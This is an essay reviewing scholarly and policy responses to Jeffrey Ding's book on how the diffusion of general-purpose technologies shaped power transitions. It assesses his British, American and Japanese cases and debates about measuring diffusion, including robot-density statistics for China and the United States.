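# Reviews and critiques of Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers

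## What the book argues and how it was received

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines how technological revolutions change which country leads the world economy. Scholars of international relations call the overtaking of one leading state by another a power transition, and many of them attribute the great transitions of the past to new technology. Britain moved ahead of its European rivals in the age of steam and mechanised industry, and the United States overtook Britain about a century later. Ding argues that the states that rose were those that brought a few very broad technologies into use across most of their economies, whether or not they had invented them. Most earlier explanations focus on the inventors and the countries they worked in.

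### The theory Ding opposes

Leading-sector theory, the older account, ties economic leadership to dominance in a few new, fast-growing industries. Gao (2025), in a review also titled *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, traces the theory to the economist Walt Rostow. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, credits its popularity to historians such as Paul Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. The theory attributes Britain's rise to cotton textiles and iron, and that of the United States to steel, chemicals and motor vehicles. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review for the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who described the mechanism as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In this account, a state that invents first and keeps its rivals out collects most of the gains while the industry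 is young, and turns them into power.

The theory has long figured in policy debates. American officials in the 1980s feared that Japan would overtake the United States because Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and semiconductors. People still make similar arguments about China. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Drezner observes that some analysts expect China to rise because it dominates green technology, while others expect little change because the United States is strong in chip design and quantum computing. Both groups assume that leading in a particular sector matters, though they disagree about which one.

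Ding disagrees with this view on three points. The first is timing. Leading-sector theorists expect a technology to add most to national power soon after its invention, when the new industry is growing fastest, whereas Ding expects the effect to build over decades. The second is which phase of a technology's life matters most. If the gains come early, innovation matters most, and a government should pay for frontier research, train the best experts and keep its secrets from leaking abroad. If the gains come late, rivals have had decades to learn of the invention, so countries differ mainly in diffusion, which Ding defined in an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) as the spread of a technology across a population of users.

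The remaining difference is whether growth comes from a few industries or from most of them. Leading-sector theorists treat Germany's dominance of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century as a textbook case. Ding looks instead at how many other industries used basic chemical processes, and argues that the United States did better by that measure. With electricity, a leading-sector theorist would ask which country's firms made and sold the best generators, while Ding would ask how many factories used electric power. Gao complains that the book does not always distinguish GPTs from leading sectors. The complaint is partly fair, because the same technology can appear on both lists, so the dispute is often about where in the economy to look for its effects.

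### From a new technology to economic leadership

The technologies in Ding's theory are general-purpose technologies, or GPTs (unrelated to OpenAI's models of the same name). A GPT keeps improving, is useful in most parts of the economy, and prompts or complements further inventions there. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Ding told ECIPE that essentially every sector of the economy could use a GPT, and that this sets artificial intelligence apart from electric vehicles or quantum technology. A better electric car, for example, mostly changes the car industry and its suppliers.

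Ding's causal chain begins with the appearance of a GPT, which has little effect at first. Wellisz dates the electrical generator to 1871 and notes that American industry did not electrify widely until decades later. A factory in the 1880s was laid out around a steam engine, with shafts and belts carrying power to every machine. Few people knew how to wire such a building, which motors to buy or whether the change was worth the money.

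Ding's answer to that shortage is GPT skill infrastructure, his term for the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a particular GPT. For electricity, this means electrical engineering courses, common standards and associations where practitioners share what works. Ding emphasizes the number of engineers and their ordinary competence, because a country can have the world's best physicists and still lack the thousands of engineers it needs to rewire its mills.

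Once such people exist, firms in one sector after another adopt the technology and, just as important, adapt it. A steelworks and a printing shop need different things from an electric motor. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the belts. Bigger savings came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Each industry has to adapt the technology separately, so the process is slow, and Ding builds this delay into his theory.

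Productivity then rises across the economy. Economists often measure this by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. A country that has gone further through these steps than its rivals grows faster for longer and becomes the economic leader. On this reasoning, the lead should also last, because it rests on many industries and on skills that a competitor needs years to build. Ding compares productivity among states that are already great powers, which he identifies by their combined economic size and efficiency. He does not claim that a small country could reach the top by diffusion alone.

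Skill infrastructure is the most important link in this chain and also the least precisely defined. Its form has changed over time. British mechanics' institutes gave night lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, while universities in the late twentieth century awarded degrees in computer science. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who reviewed the book together for the roundtable, want to know in advance which arrangements work, since it is too easy to call a country's institutions effective after a technology has spread there. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding concedes that he does not specify the arrangements, but he answers that they always serve to broaden and systematise the engineering knowledge that a given GPT requires. That is a reasonable answer for a historian, but anyone who wants to build such institutions still would not know how to design them.

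### The cases and the verdict on China

Ding tests the theory on three historical cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1780 to 1840, Britain overtook France and the Netherlands, and Ding credits the spread of mechanisation and the factory system. In the Second, from 1870 to 1914, the United States passed Britain and outdid Germany. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools and interchangeable parts, although electricity illustrates the theory well. In the Third, Japan led in several of the new electronics industries of the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely. In a statistical chapter, Ding looks beyond the great powers and tests whether, across a larger group of countries, those with more training in software engineering also computerised further.

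The last chapter applies the theory to the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, which Ding treats as the likely next general-purpose technology. He concludes that the United States is, "at present", better placed to build the skills that AI requires. *Technology Diffusion, Not Innovation* (Chong, 2025) reports that Ding took broadly the same view in a talk at Georgetown University in November 2025. He said that the United States led China in the spread of AI in several key areas, even though Chinese models were generally on a par with American ones. Under the leading-sector theory, the parity between models would matter more than the spread of AI.

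Reviewers have read this chapter differently. The reviewer for the Foundation for American Innovation stresses Ding's charge that leaders in both countries have "learned the wrong lessons" from earlier revolutions and are racing for the next discovery. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard who also wrote for the roundtable, reads Ding as saying that China did learn from those revolutions and has invested in the education and infrastructure that broad diffusion needs, though it may not overcome the barriers it faces. Gao goes further and presents Chinese vocational training as a striking confirmation of the theory, which suggests that the theory can favour China even though Ding uses it to favour the United States.

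### Prizes and reviews

The book won Georgetown's Lepgold Book Prize, for the best book in international relations published in 2024. According to GW Today's *GW Professor Wins Lepgold Prize* (2025), the award particularly emphasizes resolving critical policy challenges. Drezner, writing a few weeks after the announcement, found the book weakest in that area. The bookseller Schweitzer also lists an award from the International Studies Association's section on science, technology and art, a "Read of the Year" from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, and a place among the year's outstanding academic titles in *Choice*, a review magazine for university libraries.

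Reviews appeared in journals of several disciplines and in the policy press. The fullest discussion is the October 2025 roundtable in *Asia Policy*, with four reviews and a reply from Ding. Meacci (2025), in a review for *International Affairs* titled *Technology and the rise of great powers*, follows the argument through the three industrial revolutions to the present rivalry over AI and calls the book timely. Gao, in the history of science journal *Dynamis*, calls it "a landmark contribution" but has several reservations. Wellisz, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, almost entirely summarizes the book and ends with Ding's advice to train less-skilled workers who can use AI throughout the economy.

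Schweitzer's page for Ding's book also quotes briefly from several other reviews. *Choice* called the book "brilliant" and one of the most important in its field for years. Sebastian James Rose, writing for the scholarly network H-Net, saw its main contribution as the framework, which shifts attention from the resources of companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek to skills and diffusion over the long run. Sebastien Laye, in the *Washington Examiner*, called the book "magisterial", and Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg read it as a warning that policymakers may be running the wrong race. Publishers and booksellers use such excerpts to sell books, so they are better evidence of enthusiasm than of a reviewer's full opinion.

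The latest review, by Daniel Greene (2026) in *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*, opens at a ceremony in the Arizona desert, where President Biden toasted a new plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. One of the guests was the head of Apple. Greene remarks that Apple is the largest phone manufacturer in the world but makes no phones itself. Chips from Taiwan go into devices that other firms assemble in China or Malaysia.

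### Three positions

The responses fall into three groups, though some reviewers fit more than one. One group accepts the shift of attention from invention to diffusion and wants policymakers to do the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's reviewer compares the older view to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon, and finds the historical chapters perhaps the most persuasive part of the book. The reviewer makes the policy conclusion conditional, writing that if Ding is "even partly right", more federal money for research will not settle which power dominates the century. Wellisz raises no objection, but he mostly reports the argument without testing it.

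Historians of technology had made a similar shift earlier. Seow points to David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old*, a 2007 history that objects to equating technology with invention, and Ding confirms that Edgerton inspired him. Seow would like the idea to extend to how people maintain, modify and repair the technologies they adopt. He also asks who decides that a technology has spread successfully, and by what measure.

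A larger group accepts the shift but finds the theory incomplete. Drezner finds Ding persuasive that scholars have focused too much on leading sectors, but he calls the theory "devoid of politics" and thinks it offers little help in identifying the next general-purpose technology in advance. Wei and Solingen call the book a "tour de force" but list many things it leaves out. They note that in the 1950s the economist Albert Hirschman was already recommending investment in industries with strong links to the rest of the economy. They also want more on political "firewalls", meaning deliberate obstruction of a technology's spread, and cite the efforts of the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy.

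Wei and Solingen's most searching questions concern factors outside the country adopting a technology. Ding explains diffusion mainly by domestic institutions, but a country may also depend on foreign platforms, standards or suppliers, and a rival may be able to cut off its access. They also ask why a dominant power would let its technology flow to a challenger, as the United States did with China for several decades. Ding's reply discusses domestic politics, the comparison with Japan and the theory's use to policymakers, but barely addresses these international questions. This omission matters most for the case he cares about, competition between the United States and China, because both governments now treat access to chips as a weapon.

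Gao has reservations too, noting that informal networks of British artisans made up for weak universities and that authoritarian governments may have shortcuts to diffusion that Ding's theory misses. David Kang, the remaining contributor to the roundtable, welcomes Ding's attention to where power comes from but suspects that population and culture explain Japan's failure better than computers do. He says he does not know whether his points support or undermine Ding's approach.

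The third position is that leading industries still matter in their own right. Its clearest proponent is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose president, Robert Atkinson, discussed the book with Ding on a podcast, ITIF (2024). Three months before the book came out, ITIF's *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve US Strength and Thwart China* (2024) called for policy centred on critical technologies with both civilian and military uses, and on advanced industries that compete in international trade. ITIF has called the book "important and interesting", but whereas Ding sets out to explain lasting leadership in productivity, ITIF is also concerned with national security. A country could use AI in every office and shop and still be unable to make the things its armed forces need.

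## Do the historical cases support the theory?

Ding's argument against leading-sector theory depends on what happened in Britain, the United States and Japan. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the Oxford thesis he later developed into the book, checked each case against what leading-sector theory and his own theory predict about the timing, source and breadth of growth.

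### How Ding chose his cases

Ding sorted the possible cases by whether a technological revolution took place and whether economic leadership changed hands. He preferred cases where both happened, because nobody can trace how a cause produced an effect unless both occurred. Britain's rise and America's qualify, but the Dutch Republic's overtaking of Portugal in the early seventeenth century does not, because little new technology lay behind it. As an exception, Ding included Japan, which challenged for leadership during a technological revolution and failed. He considered the Soviet Union as a case of the same kind but rejected it because it led in none of the relevant technologies.

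Political scientists usually warn against choosing cases this way, and Ding quotes a standard textbook that calls it the "most egregious error". He answers that he is asking how technological revolutions reorder the great powers, not how often they do. That is a fair defence, but two successes cannot show how often a country spreads a technology widely and still fails to lead. To his credit, Ding picked cases that earlier scholars had explained by leading sectors, which favoured the rival theory.

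### Britain, 1780–1840

Ding dates Britain's take-off later than Walt Rostow, who placed it in the last two decades of the eighteenth century, when cotton was booming. In 1760 the Dutch had the highest income per person in the world, about 35 per cent above Britain's, and Britain first passed them in 1808. By 1840 Britain was about 10 per cent ahead of the Netherlands and 75 per cent ahead of France. The trend growth of British industry rose from 2 per cent a year to a peak of 3.8 per cent by 1825.

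Cotton fits this timetable badly. Output increased about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, and by 1801 cotton made up almost 40 per cent of Britain's major exports, but the industry's growth had been slowing since the 1780s. Cotton could also make Manchester's merchants rich without making the rest of the economy much more productive. One estimate that Ding cites credits it with 43 per cent of the increase in exports between 1800 and 1860, but only 8 per cent of the increase in national income.

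Ding's British case rests on iron and the machines built with it. A refining process from 1784 made malleable iron cheap, and workshops gradually learned to cut it precisely enough to make machinery for farms, printers, food processors and textile mills. Their lathes and boring machines remained fairly crude until about 1815 but improved quickly over the next two decades. Mechanical engineering's share of British patents rose from 18 per cent in the 1780s to 34 per cent in the 1830s.

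Gao writes of Britain's "steam revolution", and Wei and Solingen, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, start their list of widely diffused technologies with the steam engine. In the thesis, however, Ding sets steam aside because it spread too slowly. Manchester had only about 32 steam engines in 1800, a quarter of a century after James Watt's design came into use. Ding relies here on the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who in 2004 estimated how much steam added to productivity compared with water power, its closest substitute. Crafts found a modest effect until at least the 1830s and the largest one after 1850. His findings count against any reviewer who explains Britain's rise by the diffusion of steam.

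It is less clear how Ding regards the factory system. In his thesis, he dismisses it on the same grounds as steam, since small workshops still dominated the metal trades in the early nineteenth century. Yet Drezner, Wellisz in his review for the IMF (2024) and the reviewer for the Foundation for American Innovation all pair it with mechanisation when they summarise the book. Ding may have given factories more credit by 2024. The thesis and all three reviews agree on mechanisation.

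The timing supports Ding's theory less clearly than he suggests. Britain passed the Netherlands in 1808, while Napoleon's blockade was disrupting Dutch trade and before 1815, the rough date Ding uses to separate early effects from late ones. Total factor productivity grew by 0.30 per cent a year from 1780 to 1831 and by 0.75 per cent from 1831 to 1873, so much of the acceleration came at the end of Ding's period or after it. Steam was starting to matter by then, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the machines from that of the engines driving them.

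Britain also invented a great deal, producing 44 per cent of major inventions between 1811 and 1849, twice the American share. Ding replies that France was inventive too, with the Jacquard loom and chlorine bleaching among its inventions, and he cites the historian Joel Mokyr's view that Britain excelled at small improvements. But a small improvement is still an innovation, and it is often unclear whether a mechanic who altered a French machine was inventing or adopting.

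Ding also claims less about Britain than some summaries imply. He told ECIPE that he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. He asks how technology produced British leadership if technology was the driving force. Historians who give more weight to coal or empire dispute that premise, and his British case study does not address their objection.

### The United States, 1870–1914

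Sharma and Goswami (2025), analysts at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, conclude in *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions* that the United States surged ahead by spreading the use of electricity. They take their main American figures from Ding's book. Between 1870 and 1913 the American economy grew 5.3-fold and the British 2.2-fold, and the United States led in GDP per person by 1900. By 1912 it produced twice as much electricity per person as Germany and five times as much as Britain.

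These figures don't support that conclusion. The American population more than doubled over the period, so growth in total output overstates the gain in efficiency, and electricity production in 1912 cannot explain a lead that already existed in 1900. Ding himself wrote in the thesis that electricity and chemicals were still at an early stage at the turn of the century and could not account for most of America's industrial rise.

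Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable manufacture for the economic rise of the United States. A machine tool that cuts every part to the same size lets a worker assemble a product without filing each piece to fit, and the method can spread across metal-using industries. No country monopolised these inventions, but the United States used them more widely. Ding attributes this to its larger supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, many of them trained at land-grant colleges and technical institutes.

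In chemistry, where Germany led in invention, American engineers broke complicated processes into standard steps, such as distillation, that many industries could share and that became known as "unit operations". The example illustrates the theory well, but the term dates from 1915, after the period Ding studies, and by his own timeline chemicals came too late to explain why the United States pulled ahead.

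According to the thesis, workers in American manufacturing were already more productive than British ones in the early 1800s, although Britain led by every other measure. This complicates the American story, because machine tools may have widened that advantage after 1870 but cannot have started it. Ding also needs evidence from outside manufacturing to explain how the whole economy pulled ahead.

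### Which technologies count

Economic historians were arguing over the idea of a general-purpose technology (GPT) long before Ding's book. In 2003 Paul David and Gavin Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand". In 2008 Alexander Field compared eleven studies and counted 26 technologies that at least one study classed as a GPT. Only steam, electricity and information technology appeared in all eleven. If scholars cannot agree which technologies belong in the category, they can too easily add one whenever they need to explain a burst of growth.

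Ding reports this dispute himself and shows that leading sectors have the same problem. In five major works he found fifteen proposed leading sectors for his three periods, and only cotton textiles and chemicals were on every list. To limit his own discretion, he used fixed criteria and studies of patents. He excluded the car, for instance, because it has too few uses.

Field's count is still a problem for Ding. Of the three undisputed general-purpose technologies (GPTs), Ding sets aside steam in the British case and electricity in the American one. The third, computing, is decisive only in the Japanese case, where leadership did not change hands. His explanation of both actual transitions therefore depends on mechanisation and machine tools, whose status as GPTs is more open to dispute.

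The design of the tests adds to the difficulty because it gave each theory several chances to succeed. In the British case, Ding listed three candidate GPTs joined by "and/or", so diffusion theory does well if any one of them fits the timetable. He applied the same rule to leading-sector theory, which makes the comparison even-handed, and iron was a candidate for both theories.

### Japan, 1960–2000

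According to figures that Sharma and Goswami take from the book, Japan's total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1991, but by only 0.2 per cent a year in the 1990s. Over that decade, the United States extended its lead over Japan in computer use. Ding's explanation, as Seow summarizes it, is that computers did not change Japan's service industries deeply enough.

Wei and Solingen regard Japan as one of the book's best pieces of evidence, concluding that it offers "strong support" for diffusion theory over leading-sector theory. A country that dominates a new industry may also be good at spreading technology, so a success like Britain's can fit both theories. Japan had the leading sectors without the wide diffusion, which makes it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

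In the main text of his thesis, Ding counts Japan as confirming his theory, but he is more cautious about the case in a footnote. There he calls cases where both the supposed cause and the outcome are absent "conceptually problematic", since there are countless reasons why a country might not become the economic leader. Japan is such a case because it neither spread computers as widely as the United States nor overtook it.

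The footnote is the better guide. Japan is good evidence against the claim that dominating new industries is enough for economic leadership, but it cannot show that wider use of computers would have put Japan in front. The collapse of Japanese share and property prices in the early 1990s is an obvious rival explanation for the timing of the slump. Even the evidence against leading-sector theory is open to some dispute, because the leading industries had changed by the 1990s and American firms such as Microsoft and Intel dominated the new ones. Ding discusses this defence of the theory in the thesis under the name "Wintelism".

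Sharma and Goswami raise a different rival theory, that foreign threats push governments to develop and spread technology. Ding rejects this explanation for Japan because both Japan and the United States faced foreign dangers. The reviewers object that these dangers were unequal, since the United States faced the Soviet Union across the globe while Japan's worries were regional. The objection has some force, as American defence money paid for much of early computing.

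### Kang on population and culture

Kang writes that Japan had 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States 350 million, so Japan would have needed three times America's GDP per person to match the size of the American economy. The American figure is too high, since the US census counted about 249 million people in 1990 and 281 million in 2000. With roughly half the population, Japan needed about twice America's GDP per person, which was still far out of reach.

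Kang gives even more weight to culture, by which he means a country's outlook, politics and sense of urgency. Japan's economy grew by just under 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, which he blames on an unwillingness to reform. He also notes that the number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023. But much of this evidence is from after the period Ding studies. Kang also treats slow growth as both a result of complacency and evidence of it.

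His comparison with China contains another slip. He says the Chinese economy grew from $200 billion in 1990 to $11.5 trillion in 2019, at 9.5 per cent a year, but that increase would require about 15 per cent a year. Growth of 9.5 per cent a year implies a 1990 economy of about $830 billion, so the $200 billion figure is probably wrong.

In his reply, Ding addresses population but not culture. He argues that power combines economic size with efficiency, a definition he also gave in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. He cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, whose index multiplies GDP by GDP per person. Kang had pointed out that China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of America's GDP per person to have an economy of the same size. China would then score a quarter as high as the United States on Beckley's index.

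Neither scholar does this arithmetic, and it only partly supports Ding. Population still matters a great deal, though less than Kang supposes. China would match the United States on the index with half of America's GDP per person, because China's economy would then be twice as large. Japan, with half as many people as the United States, would have needed about 1.4 times America's GDP per person.

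Ding adds that Japan's challenge was "very real", since in the early 1990s its GDP reached 71 per cent of the American level and its GDP per person peaked at around 85 per cent. Those figures cannot share a price basis. With half the population, 85 per cent per person means a total of about 43 per cent, while a total of 71 per cent means about 142 per cent per person. The likeliest explanation is that the first figure uses market exchange rates, when the yen was very strong, and the second adjusts for the cost of living. The choice changes Japan's score enormously:

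| Ratio to the United States | GDP | GDP per person | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| China with an economy of equal size | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Japan, Ding's two figures together | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Japan, starting from 71% of total GDP | 0.71 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Japan, starting from 85% per person | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

Japan had caught up with the United States on one basis but had barely passed a third of the American score on the other. The same problem affects Ding's remark that China, at about 65 per cent of American GDP, has further to go than Japan did, because that figure also appears to use market exchange rates. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy is already larger than America's.

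Much of the disagreement is about what each scholar wants to explain. In the thesis, Ding uses size and efficiency to decide which states count as great powers, but he defines a power transition as one state overtaking another in productivity. A state with a smaller population can still do that. Kang is explaining why Japan never had the largest economy, and his explanation is probably right.

### The cross-country test

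The statistical chapter on software training and computer use, which Ding added after the thesis, covers developed and emerging economies between 1995 and 2020. Gao reports that the results support the theory. Wei and Solingen value the chapter because it extends the argument to many countries besides the great powers.

The test covers only one step in Ding's argument, from skills to diffusion. It does not show that wider diffusion leads to economic leadership, which few of these countries could have hoped to achieve. Causation may also run the other way, since a country with many computers has good reason to train more software engineers. And Ding had warned in the thesis that small states, even technologically advanced ones, might work differently from great powers. A positive result among small states makes the skills argument more believable but adds little to the argument about power.

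### Objections from historians and from other regions

Seow praises the precision with which Ding describes the conditions under which technology spreads, but wants him to examine how machines fare in daily use. He retells a story by the Russian writer Nikolai Leskov in which craftsmen do brilliant work fitting tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea, but leave it unable to dance. One of the craftsmen later learns that Russian soldiers are ruining their muskets by cleaning them with brick dust, but his warning never reaches the tsar. Seow uses the story to argue that power depends on upkeep as well as adoption. Applied to Ding's cases, this means that the number of machines in British or American workshops is weak evidence of how well they ran.

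Gao's objection about British artisans may be more a matter of emphasis, because Sharma and Goswami report that the book credits Britain's flexible apprenticeships as well as its institutes. The objection still matters for measuring skill infrastructure, since a researcher who counted only schools and degrees would miss people who learned a trade informally from a neighbour.

Gao also criticises the book for focusing on the English-speaking world and China. He thinks Ding's argument fits Spanish institutions' use of artisans to adapt foreign steam and electrical technology between the 1870s and the 1930s, and Barcelona's late but rapid adoption of container shipping in the 1970s. Portuguese navigational instruments in the sixteenth century and Argentina's nuclear programme under Perón fit less well, because states or armed forces spread them. Ding limits his theory to great powers at the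 technological frontier during an industrial revolution, so most of these examples fall outside it. They would still help to show whether his account of skills holds for countries that are catching up.

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen extend their objection about foreign dependence to trade rules and supply chains, which affect what a country can adopt and when. They also suggest that Ding may have the order of events reversed, and that wars or geopolitical ambitions might drive diffusion. His own material contains signs of outside influences that a study of domestic training alone would miss. British engineers helped French and Swiss firms develop their own steam technology in the mid-nineteenth century, and Japan's chipmakers had to operate under a 1986 trade agreement that Washington had pressed for.

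### How far three cases can generalise

Ding overstates his findings when he writes in the thesis that they "clearly do apply" wherever great powers face a technological revolution. His evidence is two transitions, a century apart and driven by different technologies, and one failed challenge. His evidence against leading-sector theory is stronger, because a single good counterexample can weaken the claim that dominating new industries is sufficient. Cotton's small contribution to British income and Japan's stagnation both weaken that claim somewhat.

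The claim that wide diffusion leads to economic leadership needs more evidence. In Britain and the United States, wide diffusion accompanied economic leadership, but so did other advantages. Ding's method can trace a plausible path from diffusion to leadership, but it doesn't measure how much each advantage contributed. A harder test would be a great power that spread a general-purpose technology more widely than the leader and still failed to overtake it. Wei and Solingen observe that not every top diffuser becomes dominant, but they name no example, and none of Ding's three cases is one.

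## Can diffusion be identified, measured and acted on in time?

Ding knew how each of his historical cases ended, but a government has to choose its technology policy without knowing the outcome. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Unless officials can recognise a general-purpose technology (GPT) early, he writes, Ding's contrast between GPTs and leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". For example, green technology might have more uses than AI, and a country would probably need different institutions to spread it.

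### Recognising a GPT early

Gao complains that GPTs and leading sectors overlap in two of the book's tables, and this overlap makes the problem worse. He treats it as minor, but it would be serious for an official, because the two theories recommend different policies.

Ding concedes that nobody can forecast GPTs perfectly, but replies that researchers can spot them before their full effects arrive. He mentions the European Commission's list of "key enabling technologies" and discusses the economist Sergio Petralia's work in more detail. Petralia's method starts from the three properties of a GPT that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) gave in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*: wide use, room for improvement and a tendency to make research in other industries more productive.

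Petralia, in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, looks for signs of each property in patents. He first measures how fast patenting in a technology is growing, since growth suggests that inventors still find things to improve. He then searches other patents for vocabulary peculiar to that technology. If electrical terms turn up in patents for looms and printing presses, electricity has a wide range of uses, and he measures that range by counting the technological classes to which patent offices assigned those patents. Finally, he looks at how often patents that claim the technology also claim other technologies, which indicates how well it combines with them. A technology that does well on all three measures looks like a GPT.

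Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, had already tried the approach on electrical and electronic technology between 1860 and 1930. Historians already agreed that electricity was a GPT, so a good score shows only that the method can identify a well-known GPT in hindsight. To answer Drezner, someone would have to score many technologies using only the patents available at an early date, then count how many of the high scorers never became GPTs.

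Even a reliable score would not measure diffusion, because patents record inventions, and a factory owner who buys motors from a catalogue files no patent. The score also describes a technology and not a country, so a government could use it to decide which technologies to watch but not to predict who will use them most widely. Interchangeable manufacture, which is central to Ding's American case, was partly a way of organising production, and patents capture such methods poorly. A leading-sector theorist would also look for fast growth in patenting, so that part of the score cannot settle Gao's question. With AI, researchers must first decide which patents count as AI, and different definitions produce very different sets.

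Still, a score can be useful even if it takes years to produce. In ITIF's 2024 podcast with Robert Atkinson, *General-Purpose Technologies and the Rise of Great Nations, With Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that a GPT takes about four decades to substantially affect productivity. If ten years of patents were enough to identify one, a government would have about thirty years to act. Drezner is right that Ding has not shown this can be done, but he goes too far in treating the theory as purely retrospective.

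### Good institutions and circular reasoning

A government that picks the right technology must still decide how to train people to use it. Wei and Solingen's objection to "post hoc inferences from actual outcomes" is in effect a charge of circular reasoning. Ding argues that mechanics' institutes and similar bodies helped mechanisation spread in Britain by widening the pool of skilled people. If the main evidence that these institutions were good is that mechanisation spread, the explanation can never be proved wrong, because any country's institutions will be judged by whether the technology spread there.

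Ding replies that these institutions vary in form but serve the same function. Defining them by function is reasonable, but he then needs a way to tell whether a country has broadened its engineering knowledge without looking at how widely the technology spread. Biologists, for example, recognise fish and human hearts as hearts because both pump blood, and they can check this without asking whether the animal thrived.

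Ding sometimes measures training separately from the adoption it is meant to explain. In his cross-country chapter, he does this with software training and computer use. For AI, he counts the universities able to train ordinary engineers. He can do that before AI has spread, so his prediction could turn out to be wrong.

The Soviet Union would be a harder test because it trained enormous numbers of engineers but was slow to spread computers through its economy. Ding could answer that Soviet training was too narrow or too cut off from industry, and he might be right. But unless he had said beforehand how broad training must be, he would again be judging it by the outcome. Wei and Solingen suggest looking at what makes schools reform their courses, how they attract and keep good teachers, and how universities coordinate with industry, all of which researchers could observe in advance.

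AI also raises doubt about the function itself, because Ding assumes that engineering knowledge is the scarce ingredient. That was reasonable when every mill needed someone who understood motors. But if clerks and nurses can tell an AI system what to do in ordinary language, the scarce ingredient may be knowledge of their own work. Counting computer science departments would then measure the wrong thing, and governments might find out only afterwards.

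### Counting robots

Diffusion is hard to measure even when the machines are easy to count, as with industrial robots. China is far ahead in total numbers. According to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total. American factories installed almost 38,500 and Japanese factories 36,219.

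On the ITIF podcast, Ding said robots could be a good indicator of diffusion, but he preferred to measure robots per worker because he is interested in how thoroughly a technology has spread. He also warned that the labour figures usually used for China are skewed, and that better estimates from the International Labour Organization would lower China's rate further.

Events have proved him right on this point. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* gave China 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, the third-highest rate in the world. That rate assumed a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million, the figure in IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. The federation later adopted new Chinese labour data, and IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* ranked China 22nd for 2024, with 166 robots per 10,000 workers. China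 had 2,027,000 robots that year, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), so the new rate implies about 122 million manufacturing workers. With the old workforce figure, the 2024 rate would have been about 548.

Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the newest figures, for 2025. South Korea leads with 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469. The United States is eighth with 323 and China 19th with 193, although China's rate has risen by 147 per cent since 2020.

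Atkinson said he did not disagree with Ding but wanted to adjust for wages as well. A robot costs about the same everywhere, so it pays for itself sooner where it replaces expensive workers, and Germany should therefore have more robots than the Philippines. His think tank, ITIF, compares each country's robot density with the level its wages would predict. *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) found China at 8 times the expected level in 2021 and the United States at 70 per cent of it. A later ITIF analysis (2024) raised China's figure to 12.5 times.

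Both analyses predate the revision of China's workforce figures. The old robot density for 2023 was about 3.3 times the density implied by the new series, and dividing 12.5 by the same factor leaves China at nearly 4 times the expected level. This correction is rough because the workers missing from the old figures may also earn less, which would lower the expected level and raise China's score again. Either way, the figures still support Atkinson's main point that China uses many more robots than expected from its wages, and the United States uses fewer.

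The result also depends on which workers are counted. Ding spoke of robots per worker in the labour force, whereas the federation counts only manufacturing workers. About 730 million people work in China and 160 million in the United States. US factories have about 390,000 robots. Per 10,000 workers of all kinds, China had about 28 robots in 2024 and the United States about 24. China is slightly ahead because a larger share of its people work in factories.

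| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New robots, 2025 | 354,000 | about 38,500 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2021, old workforce figures | 322 | 274 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025, new workforce figures | 193 | 323 |
| Robots per 10,000 workers in all sectors, 2024, approximate | 28 | 24 |
| Density relative to the level wages predict, old workforce figures | 12.5 times | 0.7 times |

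Ding wants to know how much a technology adds to national productivity, and for that the actual number of robots per worker matters more than how it compares with the number wages would predict. Atkinson's measure is better for judging how hard a country is pushing adoption. It can also reward waste, since a robot that would take thirty years to pay for itself raises a country's score as much as a profitable one. ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018) acknowledges that wages are not the only factor in adoption. South Korea, for instance, has large electronics and car industries, which buy most of its robots.

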